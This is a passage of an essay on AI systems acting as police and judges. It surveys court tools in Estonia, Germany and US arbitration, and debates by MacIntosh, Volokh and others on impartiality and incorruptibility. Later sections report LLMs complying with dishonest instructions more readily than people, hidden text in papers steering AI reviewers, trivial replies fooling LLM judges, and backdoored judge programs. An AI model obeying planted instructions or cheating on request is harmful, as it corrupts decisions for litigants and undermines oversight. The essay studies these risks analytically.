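# AI as police and judge: incorruptibility and impartiality weighed against the ways machine enforcers fail

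## What it means to hand policing and judging to machines

A state applies its law to particular people through policing and adjudication. Police detect breaches and act on them. Judges and other adjudicators then decide what happened, how the law applies and what the consequences should be. People do nearly all of this work, and they sometimes take bribes, favour their friends, get tired and treat similar cases differently. Some philosophers, lawyers and politicians therefore argue that artificial intelligence (AI) systems should do some or all of it instead.

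Robert Buckland, a British politician who has also sat as a part-time criminal judge, wrote *AI, Judges and Judgement* in the context of a backlog of more than 60,000 cases in the Crown Courts of England and Wales at the end of 2022. He reports the usual claims that machines would follow precedent strictly, keep a judge's personal preferences out of the result, cope with very large files and need no rest. Critics answer that such a system may fail on a case unlike those its makers had in mind or apply a rule where any sensible official would set it aside, and that the public may lose the ability to correct the system or switch it off.

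A "machine enforcer" here means an AI system that itself decides whom to stop, fine, charge or use force against. A "machine judge" is an AI system that itself decides a dispute, a question of guilt or a penalty. Giving a system either power is "delegation". A program that transcribes hearings or looks up statutes has no such power, however capable it is, and much of what the press calls robot judging is software of this kind.

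### The decisions inside a case

A criminal case is a series of separate decisions. Someone detects a breach, and someone decides whether to stop the suspect and perhaps whether to use force. Someone then decides whether to bring a charge, issue a fine or drop the matter. If the case goes further, an adjudicator finds the facts, applies the law and sets the penalty. A civil dispute, such as a claim for an unpaid bill, skips the police and begins with the adjudicator.

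Some of these decisions suit a machine much better than others. Detecting a speeding car is a measurement. Finding facts can be as simple as reading that measurement, or it can mean working out which of two witnesses is lying. Buckland illustrates the harder case with King Solomon, who proposed cutting a child in half and identified the true mother by how the two women reacted. Using force differs from both detection and fact-finding because it happens in seconds and a later ruling can't undo an injury.

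A speeding fine reduces almost the whole process of policing and judging to one speed measurement and a table of penalties. Nobody has to stop the car or restrain the driver, and nobody has to judge a witness unless the driver contests the fine. That is probably why machines began doing this work so early.

### Four degrees of delegation

Suppose a roadside camera records a car at 71 km/h on a street where the limit is 50. The driver says she was taking an injured child to hospital. A machine could take part in her case in four ways.

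The software could advise by flagging the recording and suggesting the usual fine, and an officer would decide whether to send one. If the driver contests it, a human judge hears her case, perhaps with a printout of penalties in similar cases. Nothing happens to the driver until a person acts, so strictly speaking this involves no delegation.

The software could draft decisions for a human to sign. It would write the complete fine notice or, later on, a judgment that rejects the hospital story and gives reasons. An officer or judge would read the text, change it if necessary and sign it. She would still be the legal decision-maker, but how much she actually decides depends on whether she reads the draft properly.

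The machine could decide, subject to appeal. Its notice binds the driver although no official has looked at it, and if she does nothing, she owes the money. A human hears about the injured child only if the driver objects in the right form and before the deadline, so she, rather than the state, now has to get a person involved.

The software could instead make the final decision. In that case it also rules on her objection, and no official can reverse the result, so no person ever considers the trip to the hospital.

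The degrees apply to single decisions, not whole systems. A speed camera might in practice settle how fast a car was going while an officer still decides whether to fine the driver. The degrees also matter less at some points in the chain than at others. A right of appeal gives strong protection against a fine but very little against a robot that uses force, because the injury comes before the appeal. A machine with that power in effect makes the final decision, whatever the statute provides.

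### Rules, standards and discretion

How much judgment is handed to a machine depends on the kind of legal norm it enforces. A speed limit is a "rule", which fixes the outcome in advance from stated facts, so once the speed is known there is nothing left to evaluate. "Drive with reasonable care" is a "standard", which requires someone to decide what a careful driver would have done given the road, the weather and the people nearby. A driver can comply with one and breach the other. Someone who passes a school in thick fog at 45 km/h may be careless despite keeping to the limit, while someone doing 71 on an empty street at four in the morning breaks the limit but perhaps endangers nobody.

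"Discretion" is an official's lawful freedom to choose among outcomes, including not enforcing a rule. An officer who hears about the injured child may be free to let the driver go with a warning, even though she clearly broke the rule.

Some senior lawyers who are open to machine judges would limit them to routine cases that don't call for discretion. Villu Kõve, Chief Justice of Estonia's Supreme Court, said in February 2020 that AI might handle some cases from beginning to end, "at least in standard matters precluding discretionary rights", with humans handling disputes and appeals. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Estonia* (2026), part of an Oxford survey of AI in criminal justice, quotes the remark. Buckland similarly wonders whether a trained clerk or an algorithm could deal with the thousands of formulaic matters, such as simple traffic offences, that now take up judges' time.

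### Three kinds of machine

People who argue about "AI judges" often have quite different machines in mind.

The oldest kind of machine enforcer runs on hand-coded rules. Programmers write out conditions and results, such as a set fine for exceeding the speed limit by a given amount. In *Grundlagenpapier KI 2026* (2026), the presidents of Germany's higher regional courts point out that such if-then programs fall outside the European Union's AI Act, because the Act covers systems that draw inferences and these only execute what a person wrote. They add that with classical knowledge-based systems, which are closely related and also programmed by hand, a reader can in theory reconstruct the whole path from facts to result. But hand-coded rules cover only the circumstances someone wrote into them, so a program with no rule for drivers rushing to a hospital can't take that reason for speeding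 into account.

A statistical risk score is a number that a program calculates from patterns in past cases, such as the likelihood that a defendant will commit another offence. American judges see such scores, from COMPAS and other products, when they decide on bail or sentence. A score reflects how often people with similar records did something, so it could help rank drivers by how likely they are to speed again, but it could not establish whether a particular driver committed an offence on a given day. Buckland notes that if the old records carry a prejudice, the scores will repeat it.

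Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems that are trained on text and answer in words. An LLM can read the driver's letter about her child and write several pages on whether she drove with reasonable care, which neither of the older kinds could do. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) cites a blinded study in which contract-law professors preferred AI answers to those of their fellow professors in roughly 75 percent of comparisons. But the paper also reports that two federal judges acknowledged that chambers staff had used AI in drafting orders that contained fabrications. Lauren Feiner reports in *All rise for JudgeGPT*, an article for The Verge, that Kevin Newsom, an American appeals judge who had recommended LLMs as an aid to finding the ordinary meaning of words, later admitted he was "spooked" when he got subtly different answers to the same question.

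The difference between hand-coded rules and LLMs matters for nearly every argument about machine enforcers and judges. The promise of identical treatment is most believable for hand-coded rules, which can handle the least law. LLMs can attempt all of it, but someone has to test whether they treat people identically.

### What is in use in 2026

Traffic cameras are the most familiar machine enforcers. In some places an official checks the photograph and approves the fine before it goes out, while in others the system issues the fine automatically, subject to appeal.

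Estonia is the best-known example of AI in the courts, but it is often misreported. In March 2019, *Wired* reported that Estonia had a project to design a "robot judge" for small claims. The Estonian Ministry of Justice's *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022) calls the article misleading and denies that the public sector ever had such a project "or even an ambition". People still repeat the story, including Buckland.

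The denial is fair but incomplete. Estonia has run a semi-automatic procedure for small money claims since 2006, according to the Estonian judge Kai Härmand (2023) in *AI Systems' Impact on the Recognition of Foreign Judgements*. A creditor files online, and the system generates a payment order from the information the parties supply. The Blavatnik School of Government reports that the procedure covers claims up to €8,000 and that the orders have the force of judgments, while humans keep certain tasks, such as checking that the court has jurisdiction and that the documents reach the debtor. In its denial, the ministry said that court officials carry out the procedure, with documents that need no signature. IDEAL's *The status of digitalisation in enforcement of the judgments*, a report on cross-border enforcement, lists a judge, an assistant judge and the information system itself as possible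 issuers of an order.

Where the system itself issues the payment order, the machine decides subject to objection. It decides little, because the procedure works only if the debtor raises no substantial objection, and Kalamees and Sein (2020) note in *Effective Protection of Consumers by the UCTD in Order for Payment Procedure* that usually nobody assesses any substantial evidence. Hand-coded rules are enough to turn an uncontested claim into an enforceable one, since the program doesn't have to weigh two sides of a dispute.

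The payment-order procedure is still widely used. The Estonian Courts yearbook for 2025 lists 31,120 payment-order matters, about a third fewer than the year before, alongside 37,538 civil matters. One reason for the drop may be that the courts found the procedure could not handle consumer-credit disputes. In these disputes the court must check that the lender lent responsibly, and the procedure gives it no way to do so. Härmand, who heads the civil division of her court, said that under these conditions "we're just creating more debtors", and the courts agreed to stop processing such claims for the time being, according to ERR News' *Estonian courts stop processing expedited payment orders in payday loan cases*. The justice ministry now wants AI to do some of this checking. Slides by its adviser Margit Lauri, in *Towards fully digital courts with AI*, list responsible-lending checks on claims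 before they reach a judge, and name first drafts of judgments as a next step.

Latvia has been planning a similar system, in which decisions "would not be made by a judge or any other person". A letter on behalf of its justice ministry therefore asked the Estonians how they deal with erroneous orders (Rieksta-Liepiņa, 2025, *Urgent*).

German courts have stayed lower on the scale. Air passengers' claims for compensation reached about 125,000 cases nationwide in 2023, according to a paper of the Landtag NRW, the state parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia. Frankfurt responded by testing Frauke, a program that goes from advising towards drafting: it analyses the parties' submissions, extracts data such as case details and suggests blocks of text for the judgment. *Artificial intelligence in proceedings relating to the so-called ‘Dieselgate’ scandal* (Spoenle, 2026) describes a sister project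 in Stuttgart, OLGA, which searches appeals over manipulated diesel cars for the facts the judges have specified (engine type, mileage, purchase price), sorts the cases into groups and fills in decision templates. Judges can click through to the place in the file where each fact appears, and they decide every case. Of more than 28,000 appeals, fewer than 5,000 remained in autumn 2025, although Spoenle doesn't separate OLGA's contribution from everything else the court did. Germany's justice ministry insists that a human must make the final decision and take responsibility for it, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence in court*.

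The clearest example of a machine that drafts decisions for a human to sign is the "AI Arbitrator" offered by the American Arbitration Association, a private body that settles disputes out of court. It runs on OpenAI's models, and Feiner describes how it works. Both sides must agree to use it. They submit their documents, and the system summarises the claims, builds a timeline and lists the issues. Each side can then correct the summary. A human arbitrator goes through the issues one by one, editing or approving them, after which the system drafts an award with reasons, and the arbitrator revises and signs it. The association projects that the new system will resolve disputes in 30 to 45 days instead of the current 60 to 75, with savings of at least 35 percent. So far it accepts only construction disputes that can be decided on documents alone, which the association's *MAICON 2025 Highlights*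 calls a "closed-universe" type of case. Bridget McCormack, the association's head and a former chief justice of Michigan, thinks that criminal cases and citizens' cases against the government should stay in public courtrooms.

Elsewhere AI mostly advises, often informally. Ho and Martin cite a 2026 survey of 112 American federal judges in which more than 60 percent had used at least one AI tool in their work, though only 22 percent did so weekly or daily. South Korea's Supreme Court is developing its own LLM for sentencing, at a cost of more than $7 million.

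In policing, the bolder ideas are still proposals. In 2025, during a public argument over whether number-plate cameras were legal, the head of Estonia's Police and Border Guard Board said the aim was to connect the whole network of public cameras to AI, so that the system could detect violations automatically and respond before anything serious happened. The system would only be advising officers if it alerted a patrol and left the decision to them, but it would be an enforcer if it sent out a fine or, some day, a robot. By March 2026, the police had published no exact plans, according to the Blavatnik School of Government. In their first experience with automatic detection, in 2017 and 2018, they ran cameras that compared passers-by with watchlists of suspects and wanted persons, but the cameras did not identify anyone on the lists.

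## The argument that the rule of law requires machines

Court backlogs give governments a practical reason to try machine judges. Duncan MacIntosh, a philosopher at Dalhousie University in Canada, sees a reason of principle as well. In *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, MacIntosh (2016) argues that anyone who takes the rule of law seriously should want machines to run it. He starts from weapons that select their own targets, but he treats soldiers, police officers and lawyers as the same kind of case. A state that sends an officer on patrol has already handed decisions to an agent it does not directly control, and law and morality have long had ways of regulating that.

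### MacIntosh's premises

His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The rule of law means that people live by principles that work impartially and for the benefit of all.
2. Human officials inevitably fall short of this. They are partial and weak-willed, they tire, and they can't work out everything that follows from the principles they apply.
3. People can build machines without these failings, which MacIntosh calls "unbiased and tireless engines of legal purpose".
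4. The designers have failings too, but they work at leisure, away from the pressure of a live case, while colleagues, overseers and interest groups check the result.
5. So rule-of-law values require people to automate the making, administration and enforcement of law as far as possible.

MacIntosh illustrates the idea with a civil war in which an outside power wants to arm one side but fears that its allies will use the weapons to take revenge for old religious conflicts. He thinks the outside power could support that side without helping it take revenge by sending autonomous weapons that the outside power had programmed itself.

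He also argues that a machine would not need to do every job in the legal system, since no person does. Someone who gathers evidence need not know how to select a jury, and police officers may complain about a statute but cannot rewrite it. A machine has to do only one job as well as the people who do it now, and some of those people already work much like machines. In his view, an official who decides whether to admit a refugee by scoring answers on a checklist is a very slow part of a program that policy makers wrote.

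The argument depends heavily on the premise about the designers, because without it the officials' failings would move into the code. MacIntosh himself presents the premise as a hope, though it is quite plausible for hand-coded rules. A team writing a program for speeding fines can spend weeks on drivers who are rushing to hospital, while a police officer at the roadside has a few minutes. A motoring club can also read the draft and object that it ignores these drivers. With an LLM, however, nobody writes a rule on emergencies, so reviewers have to test how it treats such drivers, and they will find only what they think to test.

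It also doesn't follow from the premises that the rule of law requires machines. If machines apply principles more impartially than people do, that is a reason to use them, but a citizen may still want an official she can question or vote out of office. MacIntosh would have to show that impartiality outweighs this.

### Rote law and deliberation

MacIntosh admits that his argument may rest on a mistaken picture of law, which he calls the rote conception, in which law is the literal and unbiased application of unambiguous rules. The alternative is the deliberation conception, in which people argue about what the rules should be, what they mean and whether they fit the case at hand, and talk of rules is little more than a convenient way of conducting that argument.

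On the rote conception, the speeding driver with the injured child owes the fine, and the only question is whether the camera was accurate. On the deliberation conception, somebody has to ask what the speed limit is for and whether it should apply to a parent driving to hospital.

Rote law is easier to automate, and MacIntosh points out that even if most law is deliberation, some areas come close to being rote. His examples are parking enforcement and income tax, where a computer checks most people's returns and no human reads them.

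MacIntosh then concedes that even if law consists of clear rules, people still have to decide whether to obey them. This concession has wider implications than he seems to acknowledge. "Knowing what law is means in part knowing that sometimes you should break it," he writes. Sometimes another law permits the breach, but he doubts that one always does. A robot that obeyed blindly would therefore fail to understand law, and its makers would have failed to automate law. To take full part in law, the robot would also need moral judgment. In a footnote, he is tempted to say that a complete legal automaton would have to be somewhat idiosyncratic, since people are entitled to put other things ahead of duty sometimes.

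This fits poorly with his premises. He wanted machines because officials let personal quirks and preferences affect their decisions, and a machine that chooses when to set the law aside could do the same. His best reply is probably the division of labour, in which the camera enforces the limit in every case and someone else in the system has the power to make exceptions. No single machine then has to understand law, but the camera is acceptable only as long as that person is really there and has time to listen.

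### The remorse scale and the random judge

MacIntosh believes that people vastly overestimate how hard it would be to build a machine judge. He asks them to imagine a sentencing machine whose only function is to give lighter sentences for more remorse. The machine cannot detect remorse, so a human interviewer talks to the offender, rates the remorse from one to ten and enters the number, which the program converts into a sentence. He admits that this sounds too crude at first, but says people might be comfortable with it on reflection, because law and morality leave so much latitude about sentences. He also suggests that our ideas of law should perhaps evolve as we try to reproduce them in machines.

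MacIntosh is right that sentencing can be coarse. A judge who takes remorse into account may be unable to explain why it was worth four months rather than six, so a formula could plausibly do this last step. But the interviewer has already done the difficult part. If one interviewer gives an offender an eight and a colleague would have given him a five, the program turns that difference into prison time, and an offender who wants a lighter sentence could try to bribe the interviewer. The human failings that MacIntosh hoped to remove are still there, one step earlier. He also assumes that if people came to accept the machine, its standard must be good enough, but they might just have gotten used to it.

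His other imaginary machine decides disputed points of law. Each party presents its interpretation, and the machine picks one at random. It then searches digitised case law for statements that entail the matching verdict and arranges them into a syllogism. If it cannot build one, it tries another interpretation, and it issues the first verdict it can support. MacIntosh says readers who didn't know the interpretation was chosen at random might find the result perfectly plausible as law. In his view "good enough is all that law ever is", since a legal question often has many defensible answers and arguably no uniquely right one.

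The example shows that a well-argued written judgment does not prove that anybody weighed the alternatives. It is less convincing as a model for a court. MacIntosh assumes that all defensible readings are equally good, or at least that any tie-breaker (he mentions social consequences) will still leave some ties for the coin. He also assumes that one of the parties has put forward a good reading, which a driver without a lawyer may not manage, and that nobody finds out about the coin.

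Suppose two parents speed down the same road to the same hospital on the same day. Both receive an impeccable judgment, but only one has to pay a fine. Neither result is biased, and no bribe could have changed the coin toss, but the two drivers have not lived under a common principle, which MacIntosh said was the purpose of the rule of law. A designer could fix this by making the machine follow its earlier verdicts, but then the coin toss in the first case would in effect make the law for everyone who came later.

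Later in the same article, MacIntosh says he would let a device choose its own behaviour only if it can do "the right things for the right reasons", at least in the settings where it is supposed to work. The random judge also seems to fail this condition, because a coin flip is not a reason. He could reply that the random judge only executes a program and doesn't choose anything, but that distinction would hardly matter to the driver who loses.

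MacIntosh thinks a machine that met his condition would have interests of its own, and perhaps even a claim to vote, because a full moral agent must care how things turn out. He concedes that this might remove the original reason for building impartial machines.

### Volokh's persuasion test

Eugene Volokh, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, avoids the problem of right reasons in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019) by proposing to judge a machine only by its output. He argues that if the machine reliably produces opinions that people regard as sound, they should accept it as a judge, however it arrives at those opinions.

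He would find out with a contest named after John Henry, the railway worker of American folk song who raced a steam drill. The program competes against, say, ten average performers on ten tasks, in this case writing judicial opinions. A panel of experts, perhaps retired judges, reads the opinions without knowing which ones the program wrote. The program passes if its opinions persuade the panel at least as often as the average contestant's do. It only has to match the average of the people it would replace, because the courts can't fill every post with the best judge. For a supreme court, that means the average of experienced appeal judges rather than ordinary trial judges.

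The program would decide a case by writing the most persuasive opinion it could for each possible result, scoring each opinion for persuasiveness, and issuing the one with the highest score. In the speeding case, it would compare an opinion upholding the fine with one cancelling it because of the emergency.

Volokh chooses persuasion as the test because people disagree about which decisions are correct, fair or wise. He distinguishes being persuaded from admiring an argument's craftsmanship. An evaluator who is persuaded has concluded that the result is right, so she has little reason to complain that its author is bad at judging. If she also wants compassion, she can score the contestants on that.

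Fact-finding needs a different test, since a persuasive account of events can be false. Volokh would give the contestants recordings of testimony from cases in which the organisers know the truth, perhaps because irrefutable evidence turned up later, and count how often each contestant reaches the right conclusion. He acknowledges that such cases are not entirely typical, because in many real disputes no one ever learns the truth.

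Even if a program did well, Volokh would first have it draft opinions for human judges and decide arbitrations between parties who agree to it. If the judges almost never had to correct its drafts, it could then become a judge, much as a law firm stops checking every brief once it has made an associate a partner. He thinks that allowing this in the United States should generally require a constitutional amendment.

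In 2019 all of this was hypothetical. The later blinded study with contract-law professors looks rather like Volokh's contest, although it tested answers to legal questions rather than decisions between two parties.

Because the contest's panel reads only the opinions, it can't tell whether one of them leaves out a document that weakens its argument. A program that selects its opinions for persuasiveness may well choose ones that do this, and better programs would make the problem worse. Volokh relies on retired judges to resist manipulation because they have spent decades listening to advocates. They would resist it better if they also had the whole case file, but the contest would then be much slower and more expensive.

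He also attaches a condition: somebody must secure the program against attack. One program might decide most of the cases in a jurisdiction, so a hacker who got into it would gain far more than someone who bribed a single judge. He says it is also conceivable that particular words in a brief would sharply change the ruling. He tentatively thinks these dangers don't rule out machine judges. But the contest is not much help in detecting them, because a program with a hidden back door that opens only in one future case could easily pass.

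### Why following rules is harder than it looks

Some critics say a machine cannot be a judge because it doesn't really follow rules. Volokh answers them by imagining two designs. Judge Hal contains the rules of law and instructions for applying them. Judge Robby might generate millions of possible opinions and screen them against the binding precedents. Volokh would appoint Robby if its opinions persuaded the panel more often, because the panel would have found them more consistent with the rules than Hal's.

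Kevin Schieman, who teaches at the United States Military Academy at West Point, gives reasons to doubt that a machine like Robby would get the right results for long. His paper *LAWS and the Law* (2022) is about lethal autonomous weapon systems and the laws of war, but most of what he says applies to policing too.

Schieman observes that laws vary widely in how specific they are. A computer instruction prescribes one act under one condition, while "treat people with respect" covers countless situations. Many laws fall somewhere in between, and their wording is often vague. A protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges armies to take "all reasonable precautions" to spare civilians in operations at sea or in the air, but what the rule requires depends on what counts as reasonable. A police officer authorized to use reasonable force faces the same difficulty. Schieman finds it hard even to state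 the exceptions to the rule he gives his son, "Don't hit people."

No one can safely read a law by itself, either. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid killing enemies "treacherously", which lawyers have generally read as a ban on assassination in wartime, though few newcomers would guess this from the text. Laws also conflict. The Geneva Conventions protect medical vehicles that carry the red cross, but rules of engagement have often let soldiers fire on unmarked vehicles that appeared to be helping the wounded, because fighters also used such vehicles to recover weapons. Anyone applying both rules needs to know why each exists.

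Schieman has some sympathy for the reply that a machine only has to comply with the law and need not follow it in any deeper sense. But he worries that a machine trained on examples of lawful conduct will learn something close to the rule instead of the rule itself. The law forbids soldiers, without exception, to target civilians intentionally. The machine may learn not to target them only in circumstances like those in its examples, and because its workings are opaque, nobody can be confident which rule it has learned. He says such systems cope well with cases that lie between known ones but struggle with cases beyond them.

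Schieman's essay is dated spring 2022 but discusses ChatGPT, so he was writing when the public had only just begun using LLMs. The point about vague language is somewhat weaker now that LLMs can discuss what counts as reasonable in a particular case. The machine that worried him also had no statement of the law to work from, whereas an LLM's operator can supply the statute and the leading cases.

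It is still unclear whether the text of the law controls an LLM's answer. The varying answers that spooked Judge Newsom were a mild version of this problem, and researchers have since tested how closely LLMs acting as judges follow the law. Schieman's general caution does not depend on the machines of 2022. He accepted that the technology might clear his hurdles far earlier than anyone could reasonably expect, but he thought larger models would make it even harder for operators to understand what the machine was doing.

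### The syntax monster

In 2024 Ebrahimi Afrouzi, a scholar at Yale Law School, argued in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* that a program should not be a judge even if it passed every test Volokh could devise and never made a mistake.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi imagines a Martian who knows the position of every particle in the universe and can calculate what ink a court's printer will put on the page, and a "syntax monster" that makes the same prediction from statistical patterns in existing texts. Both can predict every human judgment word for word, so people give them the judges' jobs. The monster rules that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings, and Tom asks why. The monster can truthfully tell him only that certain strings of characters tend to occur with certain others. This explains how the ruling came about but offers no justification for it, and he thinks Tom could reasonably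 leave "with a chuckle". An economic forecast from the monster would be fine, because nobody expects a forecast to justify anything.

He argues that machine judges would be in the monster's position because current kinds of AI work by correlation, however accurate they become. The reasons that Volokh's program prints beneath its verdict don't help, because the program didn't base its decision on them, and a bystander could have added them afterwards. If a human judge looked at every case afresh to supply a real basis, the machine's ruling would be redundant.

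The paper also suggests an answer to MacIntosh's random judge. Ebrahimi Afrouzi says that where several outcomes are defensible, the right one is right partly because an acceptable process produced it. People can defend a process on the ground that it decides by reasons, but they can't defend a coin flip with a justification attached that way.

Volokh replies that human judges are no different. They often can't say with confidence why they believed one witness over another, and afterwards they write an explanation that they hope will persuade. Ebrahimi Afrouzi answers that if this disqualified human reasons, it would undermine every court without qualifying machines. He adds that judges reason at the level of conscious thought, which on a widespread view does not reduce to the activity of neurons, whereas an algorithm reduces to the activity of its circuits.

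This seems to be the weakest point in his case. He says he assumes nothing about how brains work, but his argument requires human reasoning to be more than the process underneath it and machine reasoning to be nothing more. A defender of machine judges will deny this difference. Juries are also a problem for his argument because they give no reasons, and he admits he may have to limit it to trials without them.

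The objection may also not apply to the simplest machines. Ebrahimi Afrouzi's standard is low enough that a judge who mechanically applies a rule meets it, and a hand-coded program for speeding fines seems to meet it too. If the driver asks why she owes the money, the true answer is that she did 71 where the rule allows 50. He restricts his argument to data-driven systems, but he counts automated payment orders among its targets, and a program can issue those with hand-coded rules alone.

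For LLMs, the objection also has a practical side that doesn't depend on any theory of the mind. An appeal court often corrects a judge's reasons, and a judge who learns that she misread a statute can read it properly next time. If an LLM's printed reasons did not produce its verdict, correcting them may not change how it decides the next case. Its operators could at least check for this by altering the rule or a decisive fact in the file and seeing whether the verdict changes as the printed reasons imply.

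### Compared with what?

MacIntosh says that we have to "take people as we find them, biases and all", whereas we could make robots into perfect administrators of the law. He compares the officials we have with machines we might one day build. Critics easily make the opposite mistake by comparing today's software with an ideally wise judge. Ebrahimi Afrouzi warns against both disparaging the technology and holding it to standards that nobody applies to people.

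Volokh's choice of the average judge as the standard is fairer. So is the roboticist Ronald Arkin's standard, reported by Schieman, which asks only that robot soldiers improve on human soldiers' record. Arkin supports his case with an American army survey that found troubling attitudes among troops towards Iraqi civilians. As Schieman says, whether the robots would do better is an empirical question. So is whether machines would improve on judges, whose inconsistency researchers have measured.

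Machine judges can also be compared with improved human courts. Ebrahimi Afrouzi attributes slow and uneven justice largely to a political choice to underfund and understaff courts, so he would compare machine judges with human courts that have enough money. Volokh asks what a machine judge would offer over a human judge who already has an AI assistant. He thinks the main gain would be freedom from human prejudice, since the assistant would already make the courts much cheaper and quicker. A government that wants to delegate judgments therefore has to show that the machine does better alone than with a competent person checking it.

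It also matters whether the comparison covers single decisions or the whole system. MacIntosh wants each machine to do its job at least as well as a fallible human, and the system that the machines form together to reach a similar standard. A program could meet one condition and fail the other. Suppose human judges get five cases in a hundred wrong, and appeals to other judges correct two of them, which leaves three. A program gets only four wrong, but appeals go to a copy of the same program, which repeats the mistakes, so all four remain. The program makes fewer mistakes in single decisions, but the human courts end up with fewer wrong outcomes. If human judges heard the appeals from the program's decisions, the program's courts could easily do better than the human ones. The appeal judges might also spot a mistake that the program makes everywhere, and its operators could then correct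 it in every court at once, while a hundred human judges would each have to unlearn their own mistakes.

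## Incorruptibility

A much simpler argument for machine enforcers than MacIntosh's is that nobody can bribe a camera. An official is incorruptible if bribes, threats and personal ties don't affect her decisions. This section is about corruption for private gain, such as an officer pocketing cash or a procurement official steering a contract to a friend. A government that takes over the whole enforcement apparatus to stay in power is a different danger and belongs with loss of control.

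### Three meanings of the word

Suppose there is no injured child this time, and the speeding driver simply doesn't want to pay. She has at least three ways to avoid it.

A speed camera is completely incorruptible if incorruptibility means having no desire for a bribe. A driver could offer a police officer half the fine in cash, but this works only on someone who wants money. A camera doesn't, and it has no debts to pay off, relatives to favor, or children to protect from threats.

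She could instead call a friend who runs the camera office and ask him to cancel the fine. He is authorized to cancel fines, for instance when a camera was faulty, so he types the command and the software carries it out. A clerk given the same order might refuse, ask for it in writing or tell a journalist. Incorruptibility in this second sense means refusing a wrongful request, even from someone with the authority to give orders.

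Or she could pay a technician to change the recorded speed, or alter her number plate so that the camera misreads it. The system would then apply the rule correctly to false data and reach the wrong result, without anyone asking it for a favour. Both methods are tampering, meaning any change to a system's inputs, data, code or instructions that alters its decisions. Resistance to tampering is the third sense of incorruptibility.

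A machine can easily lack any desire for bribes and still fail on the other two counts. The friend and the technician can still be tempted, so the driver bribes one of them instead of the officer. Whether corruption falls overall depends on how many such people there are, how closely they are watched, and how much more damage each can do than a single officer could.

An officer who badly needs money but refuses a bribe shows integrity, and people would expect her to resist improper orders too. A traffic camera cannot be bribed because it has no desire for money. This makes it more dependable than the officer at the roadside, but it is no reason to expect the camera's software to reject anything else, including improper orders.

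### Does automation reduce petty bribery?

Kinshasa, the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, began installing large solar-powered robots at busy junctions in 2013. They direct traffic with red and green lights and film it. Supporters said drivers would respect the robots because a robot, unlike a traffic officer, can't take money to overlook an offence.

The robots are incorruptible only in the sense that a bribe means nothing to a machine. They can't stop a car or collect a fine, so an official has to act on the recording, and somebody could bribe him not to. In practice they are closer to traffic lights with cameras than to machine enforcers. If drivers obey them, it may be because they are big and easy to see, so smoother traffic would be weak evidence about bribery.

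Tax offices provide better evidence. *Technology, Taxation, and Corruption* (Oyebola Okunogbe and Victor Pouliquen, 2022) reports an experiment in Tajikistan in which some firms switched to filing their tax declarations online instead of handing them to an official. Firms that had probably been evading tax paid much more, most likely because they could no longer strike deals with the official. Firms that had probably been honest paid less tax and fewer bribes, which suggests that officials had been extorting money from them.

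The experiment shows that bribery comes in two forms, and automation can help with both. In one, the driver and the officer collude at the state's expense, with the driver paying the officer half the fine. In the other, the officer invents an offence and extorts money from a driver who did nothing wrong. A camera makes collusion harder because there is no officer at the roadside to bribe. It also gives the innocent driver a recording that contradicts the officer, if she can get it.

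Results for public contracts are more mixed. In *Can Electronic Procurement Improve Infrastructure Provision?* (2016), Lewis-Faupel, Neggers, Olken and Pande compared regions of India and Indonesia that moved tenders online at different times. They found no sign that governments paid lower prices, but road quality improved in India, projects in Indonesia finished with less delay, and winning bidders came more often from outside the region. These results are roughly consistent with local officials finding it harder to keep outsiders away, though easier access to information about tenders could also explain them.

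No AI system made decisions in either study. The gains seem to have come from ending meetings where people could pay bribes, which ordinary software can do. A government can therefore get much of the same reduction in petty bribery from online forms and hand-coded rules. An LLM would add something only where an official can hide a corrupt choice in a judgment, such as whether a bid is good enough.

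### Carrying out dishonest instructions

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Nature, 2025), Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues tested directly whether machines refuse wrongful requests. They used a standard measure of cheating, in which a participant sees the roll of a die and can lie to earn more, since higher reported numbers bring more money. Participants could have an agent report for them.

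Some participants instructed a machine by writing an explicit rule, some by choosing the data it learned from, and some by setting a general goal between accuracy and profit. Participants asked for more cheating when they could leave the details vague. A person who would not write "report a six whenever you see a one" may be comfortable telling a machine to aim for profit.

In other experiments, participants wrote their instructions in ordinary language, and either people or LLMs carried them out. Participants did not always ask machines to cheat more than they asked people to. But when the instructions called for full dishonesty, the LLMs were far more likely than the human agents to comply. The researchers then added guardrails, text that discouraged or forbade cheating, which reduced compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. An explicit ban on misreporting in this particular task, placed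 alongside the user's own instructions, worked best.

An instruction forbidding favours may not protect a police force or a court, because the person who writes the instructions may be the one who wants the favour. A corrupt head of a traffic camera office, for example, won't forbid the software to cancel his friends' fines. Someone else would have to put the ban where he can't remove it.

These were small-stakes games with models that are no longer current, and newer models may refuse more often. A die roll is also an unusually clear case, because the agent can see the true number. If the head of the camera office writes that the camera was faulty, an LLM has no evidence to the contrary, whereas a clerk in the same office may know that the driver is the head's sister. Better training can make a model more willing to refuse wrongful requests, but it won't give the model the facts it needs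 to recognize them.

A system built to resist suspicious instructions from its operators will sometimes resist a legitimate correction. For fines, it is probably safer to let the software obey but require two officials from different offices to approve each cancellation, and to publish how many they approve. A driver would then have to corrupt two people, and a sudden rise in cancellations would be visible.

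### Tampering with a machine that reads

When an LLM acts as a judge, a party can tamper with the process by planting text in a submission that works as an instruction to the model instead of as an argument. This is possible because LLMs receive both their instructions and the material they assess as text, and they don't always distinguish the two. A hand-coded speeding program isn't open to this kind of tampering because it accepts only a number, a place and a time.

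People have already tried to manipulate AI reviewers of scientific work. In 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei found research papers containing instructions, hidden from human readers, for AI systems to give a favourable review.

Cruder methods can work too. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao et al., 2025) found that some LLMs asked to mark answers right or wrong accepted replies with no content, such as a punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase. The models weren't deciding lawsuits, and their developers can train them against any known trick, but a court would have to worry about tricks that nobody has published.

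Planted text is in some ways worse than a bribe. It costs almost nothing, needs no accomplice inside the court, and if it works once, may work in every court that uses the same model. But it stays in the file, while a cash bribe leaves no record. The opposing party can also read the submission and has good reason to look for such text. That protection is missing when the state is the only opponent and nobody on its side reads the driver's letter, which is also when automation saves the most work.

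### Albania's AI minister

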